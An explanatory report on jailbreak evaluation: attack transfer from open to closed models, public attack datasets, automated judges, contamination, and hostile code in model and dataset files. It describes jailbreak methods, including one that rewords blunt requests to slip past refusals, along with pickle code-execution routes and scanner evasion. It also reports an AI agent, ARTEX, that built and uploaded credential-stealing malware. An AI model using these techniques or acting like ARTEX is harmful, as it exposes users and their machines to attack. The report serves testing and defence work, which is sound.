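Neither Lin's team nor Rodríguez Béjar's reports how often its closed targets answered plain requests. This probably matters less for Lin's team, which used requests from AdvBench, a public set of blunt harmful instructions. Cui and colleagues found that five of six open models answered fewer than 5% of AdvBench requests when there was no attack. In Rodríguez Béjar's study, the wording of the final request may account for more of the success. On gpt-oss-120B, the original requests never reached a score of 4, the reworded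 final messages reached it 48% of the time without the invented conversation, and the full conversations reached it 90% of the time. Without the same comparison on GPT-5, we don't know how much of the 70% depends on the conversation.

### Choosing a surrogate

A surrogate that testers choose because it is easy to attack can be a poor source of attacks on a stronger model. In Rodríguez Béjar's tests, 70% of attacks from gpt-oss-120B worked on Qwen3-8B, but only 2% of attacks from Qwen3-8B worked on gpt-oss-120B.

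A surrogate model's size only partly predicts how well its attacks transfer. Attacks found on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 worked 92% of the time on Qwen3-8B but 8% of the time on gpt-oss-20B, though both are much smaller than Llama. Cui's team generally got better transfer from larger surrogates, but poor results from LLaVA, which often answered harmful requests without an attack. A surrogate that reliably refuses harmful requests is therefore a better choice than one that is merely large, and a model whose refusals have been removed is unsuitable.

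Success on the surrogate is also a poor way to choose between attacks. Wu and colleagues developed two versions of their attack, and the one that succeeded more often on Qwen2.5-14B did worse on every other model they tried. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded 16.1% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the other version.

### What a surrogate can support

Evertz and colleagues use the term "surrogate fallacy" for drawing conclusions about one model from tests on others that do not represent it. They found it in more than a fifth of the 72 papers they reviewed. It can occur within a model family, for instance when researchers test an 8-billion-parameter model and say the result holds for the 70-billion-parameter version.

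Experiments on a surrogate can show that a type of attack is possible and help explain how it works. They can also disprove a general claim. If a developer says that a filter protects any model against encoded requests, its failure on one open model refutes that. A surrogate can also supply a list of attacks to try on the target, which may save many paid requests, as the attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1 would have done for GPT-5.

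A test on an open surrogate model can't measure the closed target's attack success rate or show that one closed model is safer than another. It also can't show that the target is safe from an attack that fails on the surrogate, since nine attacks worked on GPT-5 after failing on the much weaker DeepSeek-R1. Claims about a hosted product's filters need a test on that product.

Such a test can be small. A tester with permission could send the target the 40 attacks that worked best on the surrogate, along with the same requests in plain words, and repeat each several times. Even if every attack fails, the result applies only to those 40. The report should state whether the tester used the finished product or called the API directly.

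The published percentages also go out of date. None of the transfer results above is for Claude Fable 5 or a later Claude model, and even JailBound, from November 2026, used closed models from 2025. A team making a claim about a current model has to test that model.

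## How reliable are the public attack datasets?

A test also depends on the requests the tester sends, and many of those come from a few public lists. Lin's and Cui's teams, for example, both used AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG in 2023. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, a similar list called HarmBench, or the main datasets derived from them. A fault in one of these lists can therefore affect a lot of research.

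| Kind of dataset | Examples and number of entries | What an entry holds | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | AdvBench (520), HarmBench (200 in its standard set), JailbreakBench (100) | A plain request with no attack | How often a model complies |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak (262,000), JailbreakDB (445,752) | Usually a request that someone has disguised | Whether known attacks still work, or whether a filter catches them |
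| Prompt injections | AgentDojo, InjecAgent, CyberSecEval | An instruction hidden in an email, web page or tool output | Whether a model or agent obeys it |
| Labelled replies | JailbreakQR (400), JailMeter-Eva (330) | A request, a model's reply and a verdict | How well an automated judge agrees with people |

The lists of harmful requests overlap. StrongREJECT takes 25 of its 313 requests directly from AdvBench, so a tester who merges the two lists counts those requests twice. HarmBench and JailbreakBench include automated judges as well as lists of requests.

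Jailbreak collections are much larger because a relatively small number of techniques and requests can be combined into many prompts. WildJailbreak was built from about 5,700 real jailbreaks, grouped by technique. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied 912 of its strategies to each of 125 harmful requests, producing 114,000 prompts.

Hong and colleagues assembled JailbreakDB from 48 sources during their survey and added 1,094,122 harmless prompts from another 14. The dataset's "jailbreak" label also covers plain harmful requests. A separate column marks the prompts that use a disguise, so a tester who wants only those has to filter on that column. The source column may name a dataset, a larger collection or just an attack method, so it does not always identify a prompt's original source.

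For their main experiment, Hong's team used 100 requests from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and a third list. They chose 50 that models often answered without an attack and 50 that models rarely answered. This is a good way to compare attacks and defences, but the overall rates are not typical of harmful requests. Ministral-8B complied with 55.2% of the sample without any attack.

Prompt-injection datasets differ in what their labels mean, so the labels need checking before use. Wu and Wei built a dataset for their probes from 65 injection templates, taken from the three benchmarks in the table. Every example contains an injection, and the label records whether the hidden request is harmful, so training on those labels would not teach a filter to detect injections. Many other public datasets label texts as injections or ordinary input. These can test a filter, but testing an agent also requires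 tools and a task for it to do.

Labelled replies take the most work to produce. For JailbreakQR, researchers ran five attacks on four models, using 260 harmful questions, and sampled 400 of the replies. Three people labelled each reply as failed, partly successful or successful, and the majority label was used. JailMeter-Eva has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, excluding refusals, and people judged 73 of them successful. Other datasets rely partly on machines. In the AEGIS 2.0 data that Wu and Wei used, people labelled 43% of the rows and a panel of language models labelled 31%. The rest are synthetic refusals.

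### Near-duplicates

Golchin and Wetter looked for near-duplicates by turning each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared every pair of requests by cosine similarity:

*similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)*

Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity score of 1. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to another request in the dataset, and at 0.99 more than 11% were. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at the same threshold.

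Golchin and Wetter grouped similar requests at a threshold of 0.9 and kept one from each group, which reduced AdvBench from 520 requests to 207. That is only an estimate of the number of distinct intents, because there is no standard threshold and two requests with nearly the same wording can have different targets. Their figures for HarmBench at 0.9 also conflict, since they describe it as 85% unique but kept all 200 requests.

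Duplicates affect a success rate, as this invented example shows. A tester sends the bookshop's model 100 prompts that ask for the endings of novels. The prompts cover only 40 novels, so they express 40 distinct intents. Ten bestsellers have seven prompts each, and the other 30 novels have one each. The model reveals the endings of seven bestsellers, each in response to just one of the seven prompts about it, and the endings of 15 of the other novels.

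| Way of counting | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt counts once | 22 ÷ 100 | 22% |
| Every novel counts once, using the average over its prompts | (7 × 1/7 + 15) ÷ 40 | 40% |
| A novel counts as a success if any prompt works | 22 ÷ 40 | 55% |

Keeping one random prompt per novel would give a rate of 40% on average, nearly double the original, because the model refused most of the repeated prompts about bestsellers. If it had refused few of them, deduplication would have lowered the rate. The 55% instead measures success for an attacker who keeps trying, but it counts seven attempts for each bestseller and only one for each of the other novels.

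Deduplication also makes the uncertainty clearer. With 100 independent prompts, the 95% interval around 22% would be about ±8 points. With one prompt for each of 40 novels, the interval around 40% is ±15 points. The same caution applies to Hossain's 114,000 prompts, which cover at most 125 harmful requests. They provide plenty of evidence about disguises but little about new kinds of request.

### Words that give the answer away

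Many requests in AdvBench and HarmBench are openly criminal. Golchin and Wetter listed the most common words and phrases in the two datasets and found expressions such as "steal", "identity theft" and "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers rarely write like this, though they did not compare the lists with a sample of real attacks.

To measure the effect, they had GPT-5.1 reword the requests without such language while keeping the harmful aim, and sent both versions to ten models. Rewording raised the average success rate from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. On StrongREJECT, which they had not used to develop the method, the rate rose from 3.5% to 88.1%.

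Vocabulary may not explain the whole increase, because the rewording also moved requests into settings such as a game world, and fiction is itself a jailbreak technique. GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and judged the replies, so any weakness it has could affect both steps. Still, the gap is too large to ignore. A low success rate on the original AdvBench requests is good evidence that a model refuses blunt requests, but not that it refuses disguised ones.

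Loaded words cause a different problem in datasets used to train or test filters, because a classifier can score well from the words alone. Wu and Wei examined 26 public safety datasets. On the 14 where they could run the test, they trained a simple classifier that counts only words and two-word phrases. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On seven of the 14, a probe also scored at least 0.90 after training on 32 labelled examples.

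Such labels may be correct, since harmful requests often use different words from harmless ones. But a filter that scores 0.95 on one of these datasets may have learned little more than a list of suspicious words, which an attacker can avoid. A word-counting classifier is quick to train, so anyone who reports a filter's score can also report the classifier's score for comparison.

These clues are hard to remove. When Wu and Wei wrote their matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, a program tracked words that kept appearing on only one side. Even so, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Editing reduced the difference to 7,377, out of more than 500,000 pairs. A separate check flagged about 5% of the pairs as possibly mislabeled, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, but Wu and Wei kept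 those pairs in the dataset.

### How automated judges decide

Few teams can afford to pay people to read thousands of replies, so most use an automated judge. The simplest kind searches for refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a successful attack, even if the reply is friendly but useless. Other judges are language models that classify each reply as harmful or not.

Two error measures are useful here. Precision is the share of the judge's successes that people also call successes. Recall is the share of people's successes that the judge finds. F1 combines them, and is high only when both are high:

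*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with the human labels in JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva. Five of the six need a general language model, and Mu ran all five on the same Qwen model with its refusals removed. An ordinary model might have refused to assess the material. The results for four of the judges on JailbreakQR follow.

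| Judge | How it decides | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | Splits the request into weighted questions and scores the reply on each | 92.5% |
| StrongREJECT | Checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the reply is | 89.8% |
| HarmBench | Uses a classifier trained to recognise harmful behaviour | 88.5% |
| JailbreakBench | Asks a language model for one overall verdict | 81.2% |

Judges that break the decision into parts did best. The same team created JADES and JailbreakQR, so JailbreakQR could have favoured JADES, but JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva.

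Accuracy can hide a judge's mistakes. On JailMeter-Eva, the JailbreakBench judge classified 85.5% of the replies correctly, but a judge that called every attack a failure would have scored 77.9%. Mu's percentages imply that the JailbreakBench judge found 55 of the 73 real successes and counted 30 failures as successes. It would therefore have reported a success rate of 25.8%, which is close to the 22.1% from the human labels only because many of its 48 errors cancelled out.

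Errors do not always cancel. In general,

*judged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate*

The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge calls successes. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of attacks over long conversations, had two doctoral students in cybersecurity label a sample of conversations by hand. From 279 of these, it estimated that its judge had a false-positive rate of 12% and missed 15% of successes. This judge would report a success rate of about 16% if the true rate were 5%, and about 70% if it were 80%. *ATTCK-R* puts the resulting error in the success rate at roughly ±2.5 points, but with these error rates the error is that small only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%.

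A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them:

*true rate = (judged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)*

With the same judge, a reported 30% becomes about 25% after correction. The correction works only if the judge's error rates also apply to the new replies, and often they don't. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that did well on ordinary data could become unreliable when the attack, the target model or the type of harm changed.

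The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled replies from HarmBench. A dedicated classifier, the kind of judge HarmBench itself uses, found 97% of the successful attacks with 84% precision. Three general chat models had similar or better precision but found only 6% to 65% of the successful attacks. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful reply reversed the chat models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time.

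Even one judge can give very different results depending on its input. The HarmBench classifier takes a reply and a description of the harmful behaviour. Hong's team ran it twice on the same saved replies to an attack that disguises the request. It marked 83% to 94% of the replies as harmful when the description was the disguised prompt, depending on which model had helped write the attack. It marked 3% to 18% as harmful when the description was the original request. The team has no human labels for these replies, so we don't know which figures are closer to the truth.

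Human annotators also disagree about whether a reply is harmful. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on 76% of 288 replies, while a GPT-5-mini judge agreed with each of them slightly more than 80% of the time. The labels used to select the replies marked half of them as harmful, so two people guessing at random would have agreed on about 50%. When people disagree this often, a judge's agreement with them is weak evidence that its verdicts are correct.

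### Successful replies that are wrong

A model can agree to help and then give instructions that don't work. Some judges count this as a successful attack because the reply is detailed and on topic. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa et al., 2026) introduces SEAV, a judge designed to catch such cases. It divides a reply into steps, checks each step with a web search, checks that the steps are in a workable order, and scores how far someone could get by following them.

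The team applied SEAV to multi-step replies that four public datasets had marked as successful jailbreaks.

| Dataset | Marked successful | Still successful under SEAV | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 53 | 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 34.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 51.0% |

These are disagreements between SEAV and the original labels, and nobody independently determined which was right. The samples are also small, so the 95% interval for JailbreakBench is wide, from about 37% to 65%.

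SEAV also makes many mistakes. In another test, the team collected 154 replies in which models gave deliberately false answers instead of refusing. SEAV marked 42% of them as successful, compared with 57% to 96% for five existing judging methods. With GLM-5 instead of Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, SEAV marked 18% as successful. SEAV can also pass instructions that are correct but too vague to use, such as "drill a hole". It costs about $200 per 1,000 replies, so a team might use it only on replies that a cheaper judge has marked as successful.

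Whether a wrong answer should count as a successful attack depends on what the researcher is measuring. A researcher measuring how much real help an attacker gets should exclude it. It should be included in a test of whether the model refuses, because the model still didn't refuse. Wu and Wadhwa's team accepts that for some requests, such as those for biological weapons, any answer other than a refusal is a failure.

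### When test data gets into training data

Developers train models on web text and public safety datasets, so a test set can enter the training data soon after its release. A model may then refuse a request because it trained on that exact request, but still answer a similar one it hasn't seen. In a jailbreak test, this contamination makes the model look safer than it is.

Evertz and colleagues measured how much leaked test data can raise a score, using three datasets of code samples labelled as secure or flawed instead of jailbreaks. They trained CodeT5+, a language model for code, on 60% of each dataset and kept 20% for the final test. They then repeated the training with part of the test set mixed in. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and larger leaks raised it almost in proportion.

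The experiment probably overstates the effect of a dataset being included in a model's training data from the web, because the leaked examples came with the correct answers and the model trained on them for ten rounds. The experiment does show that even a partial leak can inflate a score, but the size of the effect for jailbreak lists is unknown.

Contamination, meaning that a model has already trained on a dataset, is hard to detect from the model's outputs. Evertz's team took 100 code-change descriptions and 100 functions from one of the datasets, gave seven well-known models the first half of each, and asked for the rest. None of the models reproduced any of them, even approximately. The team regards this as strong evidence that the models had not trained on the data. But when the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 of the descriptions, it still could not reproduce any. A model can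 evidently be trained on a text without being able to reproduce it, so the test may miss contamination.

In the team's review of 72 security papers, 20 definitely had leakage in at least part of the work. Another 27 probably did, for example because the test data was public before the model's training ended. Only 10 of these 47 papers discussed the problem.

The safest test data is newer than the model, because the model can't have trained on it. For jailbreaks, a tester can write new requests in the style of a public list and keep them private. If the model refuses the public requests much more often than the new ones, it may have trained on the list. The new requests need to be as blunt as the public ones, or the comparison will measure the effect of wording.

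### Checks before using a dataset

A tester can start by reading 50 random entries, which will often reveal repeated requests, odd labels and entries that don't suit the test. The dataset's documentation should state who or what assigned the labels and what they mean. For a generated dataset, the number of original requests matters more than the number of prompts. The tester can then remove near-duplicates, train a word-counting classifier to see how easy the labels are to guess, and compare the dataset's release date with the model's training cutoff.

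Researchers need to check the judge separately on replies from their own experiment. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends reporting a judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample. If two people label the same replies independently, researchers can also report how often the two agreed.

Each source in a large collection may have its own licence terms. Re-uploading someone else's data under a permissive licence doesn't remove the original restrictions. Before publishing results, a tester should also check whether they are allowed to share the data. SEAV's developers, for instance, could not redistribute two of the datasets they used.

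Even careful teams can have difficulty tracing a dataset's sources. Wu and Wei documented their datasets in detail, but they no longer have the collection scripts for 17 of the 31 sources of their harmful requests.

Personal data can appear in both prompts and replies. One public dataset that Wu and Wei used includes a request for a named person's credit card details and a reply that appears to supply them. The model may have invented the number, but a tester can't safely assume so. Collections of real users' conversations may also contain names, addresses or medical details that nobody agreed to publish. A tester should search for such details before storing or sharing the data, remove any that the experiment does not need, and avoid sending those that remain to a hosted judge.

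Like models, datasets change, so the tester should record the commit and keep a copy. The tester should also check which files the repository contains before loading it, because some datasets can run code.

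## How can loading a model or dataset run hostile code?

Loading a download can run hostile code in three main ways. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out as it reads them. A repository can include Python files that the loading software runs. A configuration file can direct that software to code stored elsewhere. The code has the same permissions as the person or program that loads the download, so it can read their files, copy access tokens from the machine and connect to other computers.

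### Pickle files

Pickle can save almost any Python object, including a whole neural network. It stores the object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Python carries out the instructions in order on a stack, a pile of values where each instruction adds something to the top or takes something off. The instructions for one matrix of weights might work like this.

| Step | Instruction | On the stack afterwards |
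|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import the function that builds a matrix | The function |
| 2 | Add the matrix's dimensions and numbers | The function, the dimensions and the numbers |
| 3 | Call the function with those values | The finished matrix |
| 4 | Stop | Nothing, because Python hands the matrix to the program that loaded the file |

The danger comes from steps 1 and 3. The import instruction accepts the name of nearly any function on the machine, and the call instruction runs that function with whatever values the file supplies. Programmers need this freedom because some objects require a special function to rebuild them. But an attacker can write a file that imports a function for running operating-system commands and calls it with a command the attacker chose.

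The file can go on to build a working model, so the user may notice nothing. Kellas and colleagues point out that a pickle file can also delay the hostile code by replacing one of the loaded model's functions, so that the code runs when the user first calls that function. Users may not realise they have a pickle file, because PyTorch, the most common library for building models, normally puts one inside a ZIP archive with an ending such as `.bin` or `.pt`.

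The safetensors format has no way to name or call a function. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of the header, which is structured text that lists each matrix's name, dimensions and number type, and the positions where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at 16 bits per number, the header might give the positions 0 and 33,554,432, and the software copies the bytes between them into memory.

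New models use pickle less than old ones. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. The March 2025 figure of 44.9% covered popular repositories of any age. Large developers now mostly release language models as safetensors or GGUF, but people who adapt those models sometimes add pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned copies of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file holding the training settings. Running the model doesn't require loading that file.

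### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch has a loading mode called "weights only", which still follows pickle instructions but blocks imports of anything outside a short list of approved functions. It has been the default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues tested it on the 84 malicious files in their collection, and it stopped all of them.

PyTorch's list of allowed functions also blocks many harmless files. The team examined 1,426 repositories from a sample of popular ones that offered only pickle files. In 219 (15.4%), at least one file used a function outside the list, so PyTorch would refuse to load it. Many of the 36 functions responsible came from ordinary libraries such as NumPy. Users can add functions to the list, but they have to work out for themselves which are safe.

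Some library developers switch off PyTorch's restricted mode. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this because its models need functions that PyTorch does not approve. Anyone who loads a model through Flair therefore loses the protection, even with a recent version of PyTorch. Hugging Face's scanner also flagged one popular Flair model. To confirm it was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to review the model's instructions and then read Flair's source code, which few users would do.

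In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report an attack that gets past the restricted mode, and they believe it is the first to do so. The attack interferes with the software around the functions on the approved list and does not rely on a flaw in the functions themselves. Qin and colleagues could therefore still be right when they wrote, later that year, that nobody had found a way to misuse those functions. The restricted mode is still much safer than ordinary loading, but it may not be enough on its own to protect a user who has to open an untrusted pickle file.

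### Python code in the repository

Avoiding pickle does not protect a user who runs hostile Python code from the repository itself. Developers who define a model's architecture in their own Python files name the relevant classes in `config.json`. The Transformers library runs these files only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. This option does not check the code, so the user is vouching for it, usually without having read it.

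ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) relays the security company JFrog's discovery, in November 2026, of a set of malicious repositories that used this route. On 24 November, a new Hugging Face account published what appeared to be a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The repository contained a credential-stealing program, and its configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code. Anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` on would have run that code before Transformers read any weights.

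The attacker had prepared two other routes in case the first failed. Two pickle files held the same hostile code, and the chat template tried to escape the sandbox in which Transformers runs templates. PyTorch's default mode would have blocked the pickle files, and Transformers would have contained the template. But some other servers run templates without a sandbox, and the template attack could have worked there.

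The program searched for passwords and keys in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to running programs. It also looked for a token that gives access to Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, and collected details of the machine and its graphics cards. It then uploaded everything to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. A company watching for connections to unfamiliar sites might have missed the upload, since a machine that downloads models contacts Hugging Face anyway.

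The program first stole data from the attacker's own computer, where it had been created. It ran there fourteen seconds after the upload and published what it found, including an API key, a database password and a list of tasks. From this data, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent.

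Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model. This one had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The code looked for the storage folders and database settings of what seemed to be one system for serving models. That day Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories, nine of which were only tests. JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen anything from a real victim.

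ThreatRoundup advises people to read a repository's Python files before turning the option on, and to specify the exact commit they read. Otherwise, the owner can publish harmless code, wait for people to approve it, and then replace it with hostile code.

### A configuration file that ran code anyway

Until March 2026, a malicious model could run code through Transformers even with `trust_remote_code` off. *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the flaw as critical and lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Version 5.3.0 fixes it.

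Transformers can download faster code for parts of a model's calculation from Hugging Face. The library kept the location of this code in an internal setting that model files were not supposed to control. But it copied settings from `config.json` without filtering out the internal ones, so an attacker could point this setting to their own repository. When someone loaded the model with the standard command, Transformers downloaded the attacker's Python code and ran it with that person's full permissions. This happened whatever the value of `trust_remote_code`, and the user saw no sign of it.

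An attacker could have taken control of a tester's machine even if the tester had chosen a model with safetensors weights, checked that its repository contained no Python files and left `trust_remote_code` off. The only sign was an unusual line in a configuration file, which most people never open.

VPNCentral's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs* dates the flaw to late August 2025. That would make the earliest versions safe, although NVD does not exempt them. The fix stops configuration files from changing the internal settings involved and limits downloads of this kind to a trusted part of the hub. The NVD entry appeared on 24 May 2026, about two months after the fix, so people who rely on the database learned of the problem late. Researchers who use an old version of Transformers to repeat an earlier experiment may still be exposed to the flaw.

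### Datasets

Loading a dataset can run hostile code, just as loading a model can. For years, Hugging Face's Datasets library let authors include a Python script that downloaded and arranged their data, and loading the dataset ran the script. In 2024 the library began requiring users to turn on `trust_remote_code` first. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, dropped support for the scripts, and authors now publish their data in standard formats such as Parquet. But many older datasets still depend on a script, and someone who installs an old version of the library to load one can run its code.

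Data files can also contain pickle. NumPy, a library for numerical work, uses pickle to save arrays of arbitrary Python objects. It does not load these files by default, but a user can override this, and a tutorial or a dataset's instructions may include that step.

A dataset without scripts can still be risky, because its configuration can affect how software processes the data. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a loader that followed a dataset's configuration first revealed the server's own files and then ran code through a template, according to Elastic's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

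### How scanners decide what is dangerous

Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files and displays the results. Most pickle scanners identify the functions a file would import, without loading the file. Some flag functions on a denylist of those known to be dangerous, while others flag any function that isn't on an allowlist of those known to be safe. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list and leaves the user to judge functions that are on neither.

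Neither a denylist nor an allowlist can be complete. Python has only a few basic functions for running arbitrary code, but thousands of functions in other libraries call them. A denylist would have to include all of these, and developers keep writing more. An allowlist would have to include every function that any harmless model needs, and those functions also change as libraries develop.

Another problem is that some functions have both good and bad uses, which a longer list can't solve. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Pickle files for many image-recognition models in the YOLO family use it to rebuild the model, but an attacker could use it as one step in an attack. Qin and colleagues looked at Hugging Face's results for 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories. The site labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The team inspected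 all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`. Users have good reason to start ignoring both warnings if a third of files are labelled "caution" and the "unsafe" label is usually wrong.

A scanner can also fail before it checks a file against its list. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged as unsafe. The company named the technique nullifAI. Both models contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's computer and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

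ReversingLabs found two probable reasons for the failure. The models used a compression format other than PyTorch's usual one, and the scanner apparently did not open it. Their pickle data was also damaged at a point after the hostile instructions. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error. Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, so the hostile code has already run by the time Python reaches the damaged part. The company confirmed this with harmless test files that wrote a line of text to disk. PickleScan flagged the intact file but found no dangerous function in the damaged one, even though both wrote the text when loaded.

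The models probably posed little threat to ordinary users. PyTorch's standard loading function can't open the unusual compression format either, so a victim would have had to unpack the file some other way. Neither model imitated a popular one, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the technique. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in damaged files.

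### How much scanners miss

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) have since searched for such gaps systematically in *The Art of Hide and Seek*. They studied five machine-learning libraries and found 22 routes by which loading a model could run pickle instructions. All four scanners they tested missed 19 of the 22. They also found nine ways to make a scanner fail with an error, seven of which worked on every scanner. They collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner failed to flag 89% of them.

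Pradhan and colleagues tested ten scanners and four model hubs in 2026. Their most effective attack evaded detection 63% of the time.

These figures measure how well a scanner performs against an attacker who has studied it. The researchers designed the test files to avoid detection, so the figures do not mean that scanners miss 63% or 89% of the malicious files on Hugging Face. The results also go out of date as developers respond. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the affected developers, and Pradhan's team later found that six of eight scanners caught an example of Liu's attacks. But when Qin and colleagues ran three current scanners on seven files that used Liu's loading routes, none could scan any of the files. Adding a function to a scanner's list is easy, but making the scanner open files in every way that a machine-learning library can is much harder.

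Scanners do better on malicious files that other people have found. Kellas and colleagues collected 84, most of which earlier researchers had found on Hugging Face, and tested two scanners on them. ModelScan, which uses a denylist, missed nine, five of which used functions not on its list. ModelTracer, which loads the file and monitors what it does, missed 40, largely because it checks for only a few kinds of activity and ignores file reads and writes. It also has to run the hostile code to detect it, so it is safe to use only on an isolated machine.

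### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to be as strict as PyTorch's restricted mode while loading more benign models. It makes a separate allowlist of functions for each kind of model, because loading a Flair model requires different functions from loading a YOLO model. Neither requires a function that runs operating-system commands.

PickleBall works out the list from the library's source code, before it reads any model file. The user or the library's developer specifies which class of object the file should contain. PickleBall starts at that class's definition and finds the types of all its parts, then the types of their parts, and so on. If a class has a special function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall adds that function to the list. The result is two lists, a long one of things that a file may import (1,186 entries for Flair) and a much shorter one of functions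 that it may call (62 for Flair).

PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader with one that enforces both lists. If a file tries to import something forbidden, the loader substitutes an empty placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This allows harmless models to load even if they contain leftovers from training, such as the training software's settings, that aren't needed to run the model. The placeholder contains no code to run, so an attacker gains nothing from it.

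The team tested PickleBall on the 84 malicious files and on 252 benign models made with 16 libraries. A benign model counted as accepted only if it loaded, completed a task and gave the same result as with the ordinary loader.

| Defence | Malicious files stopped (of 84) | Benign models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | 44 (52.4%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelScan | 75 (89.3%) | 236 (93.7%) |
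| PyTorch's restricted mode | 84 (100%) | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 201 (79.8%) |

All of PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's restricted mode came from four libraries: Flair, PyAnnote (for speech) and two versions of YOLO. The restricted mode rejected all 95 models made with these libraries, while PickleBall accepted 46, including 17 of the 18 Flair models. However, PickleBall rejected two models from another library that the restricted mode accepted. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models, whose files refer to some functions by a different name from the one on the list. Better handling of names might therefore fix most of the failures.

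The acceptance rates are not estimates for Hugging Face as a whole, because the team deliberately chose libraries with their own model classes, and Sentence Transformers alone supplied 76 of the 252 models. The count of malicious files is also one too high. Qin and colleagues later ran one of the 84 in an isolated environment and concluded that it was harmless, so PickleBall and the restricted mode had each wrongly blocked it.

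Making a list took between 9 and 30 seconds per library, and a new one is needed only when the library's code changes. Enforcing the list added less than 3% to loading time on average. The analysis handles some features of Python poorly, and Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five libraries before PickleBall could process them. An attacker might also find a harmful way to combine functions that the list permits. They knew of no such attack but did not rule one out.

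### DITTO

PickleBall would be of little use to someone who does not know which library made a file, or who wants to find out what a suspicious file would do. Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, for that purpose. It examines how a file uses the functions it imports, not just which functions it imports.

DITTO lets the normal machine-learning library open the file, then takes over just before Python would run the pickle instructions. It therefore gets the same instructions that an ordinary user's computer would run, however the attacker packed them. It runs harmless steps as usual, but when an instruction would import, call or change something outside PyTorch's approved list, DITTO only records what would have happened.

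The full record averages about 3,000 entries, which is usually far too long to study. DITTO keeps only the entries that involve a potentially dangerous function and the earlier steps that led to them, which leaves about 400. A language model then assesses whether each use makes sense as part of rebuilding a model and gives reasons. For one YOLO model, it identified `getattr` as fetching a normal part of the network and classified the file as benign. For a malicious file, it identified that the file passed a string of code to a function that runs such strings.

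The team tested DITTO and three other scanners on 959 benign files and 92 malicious ones. Fickling uses an allowlist.

| Scanner | Files it could scan (of 1,051) | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.2 seconds |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.2 seconds |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.2 seconds |
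| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 seconds |

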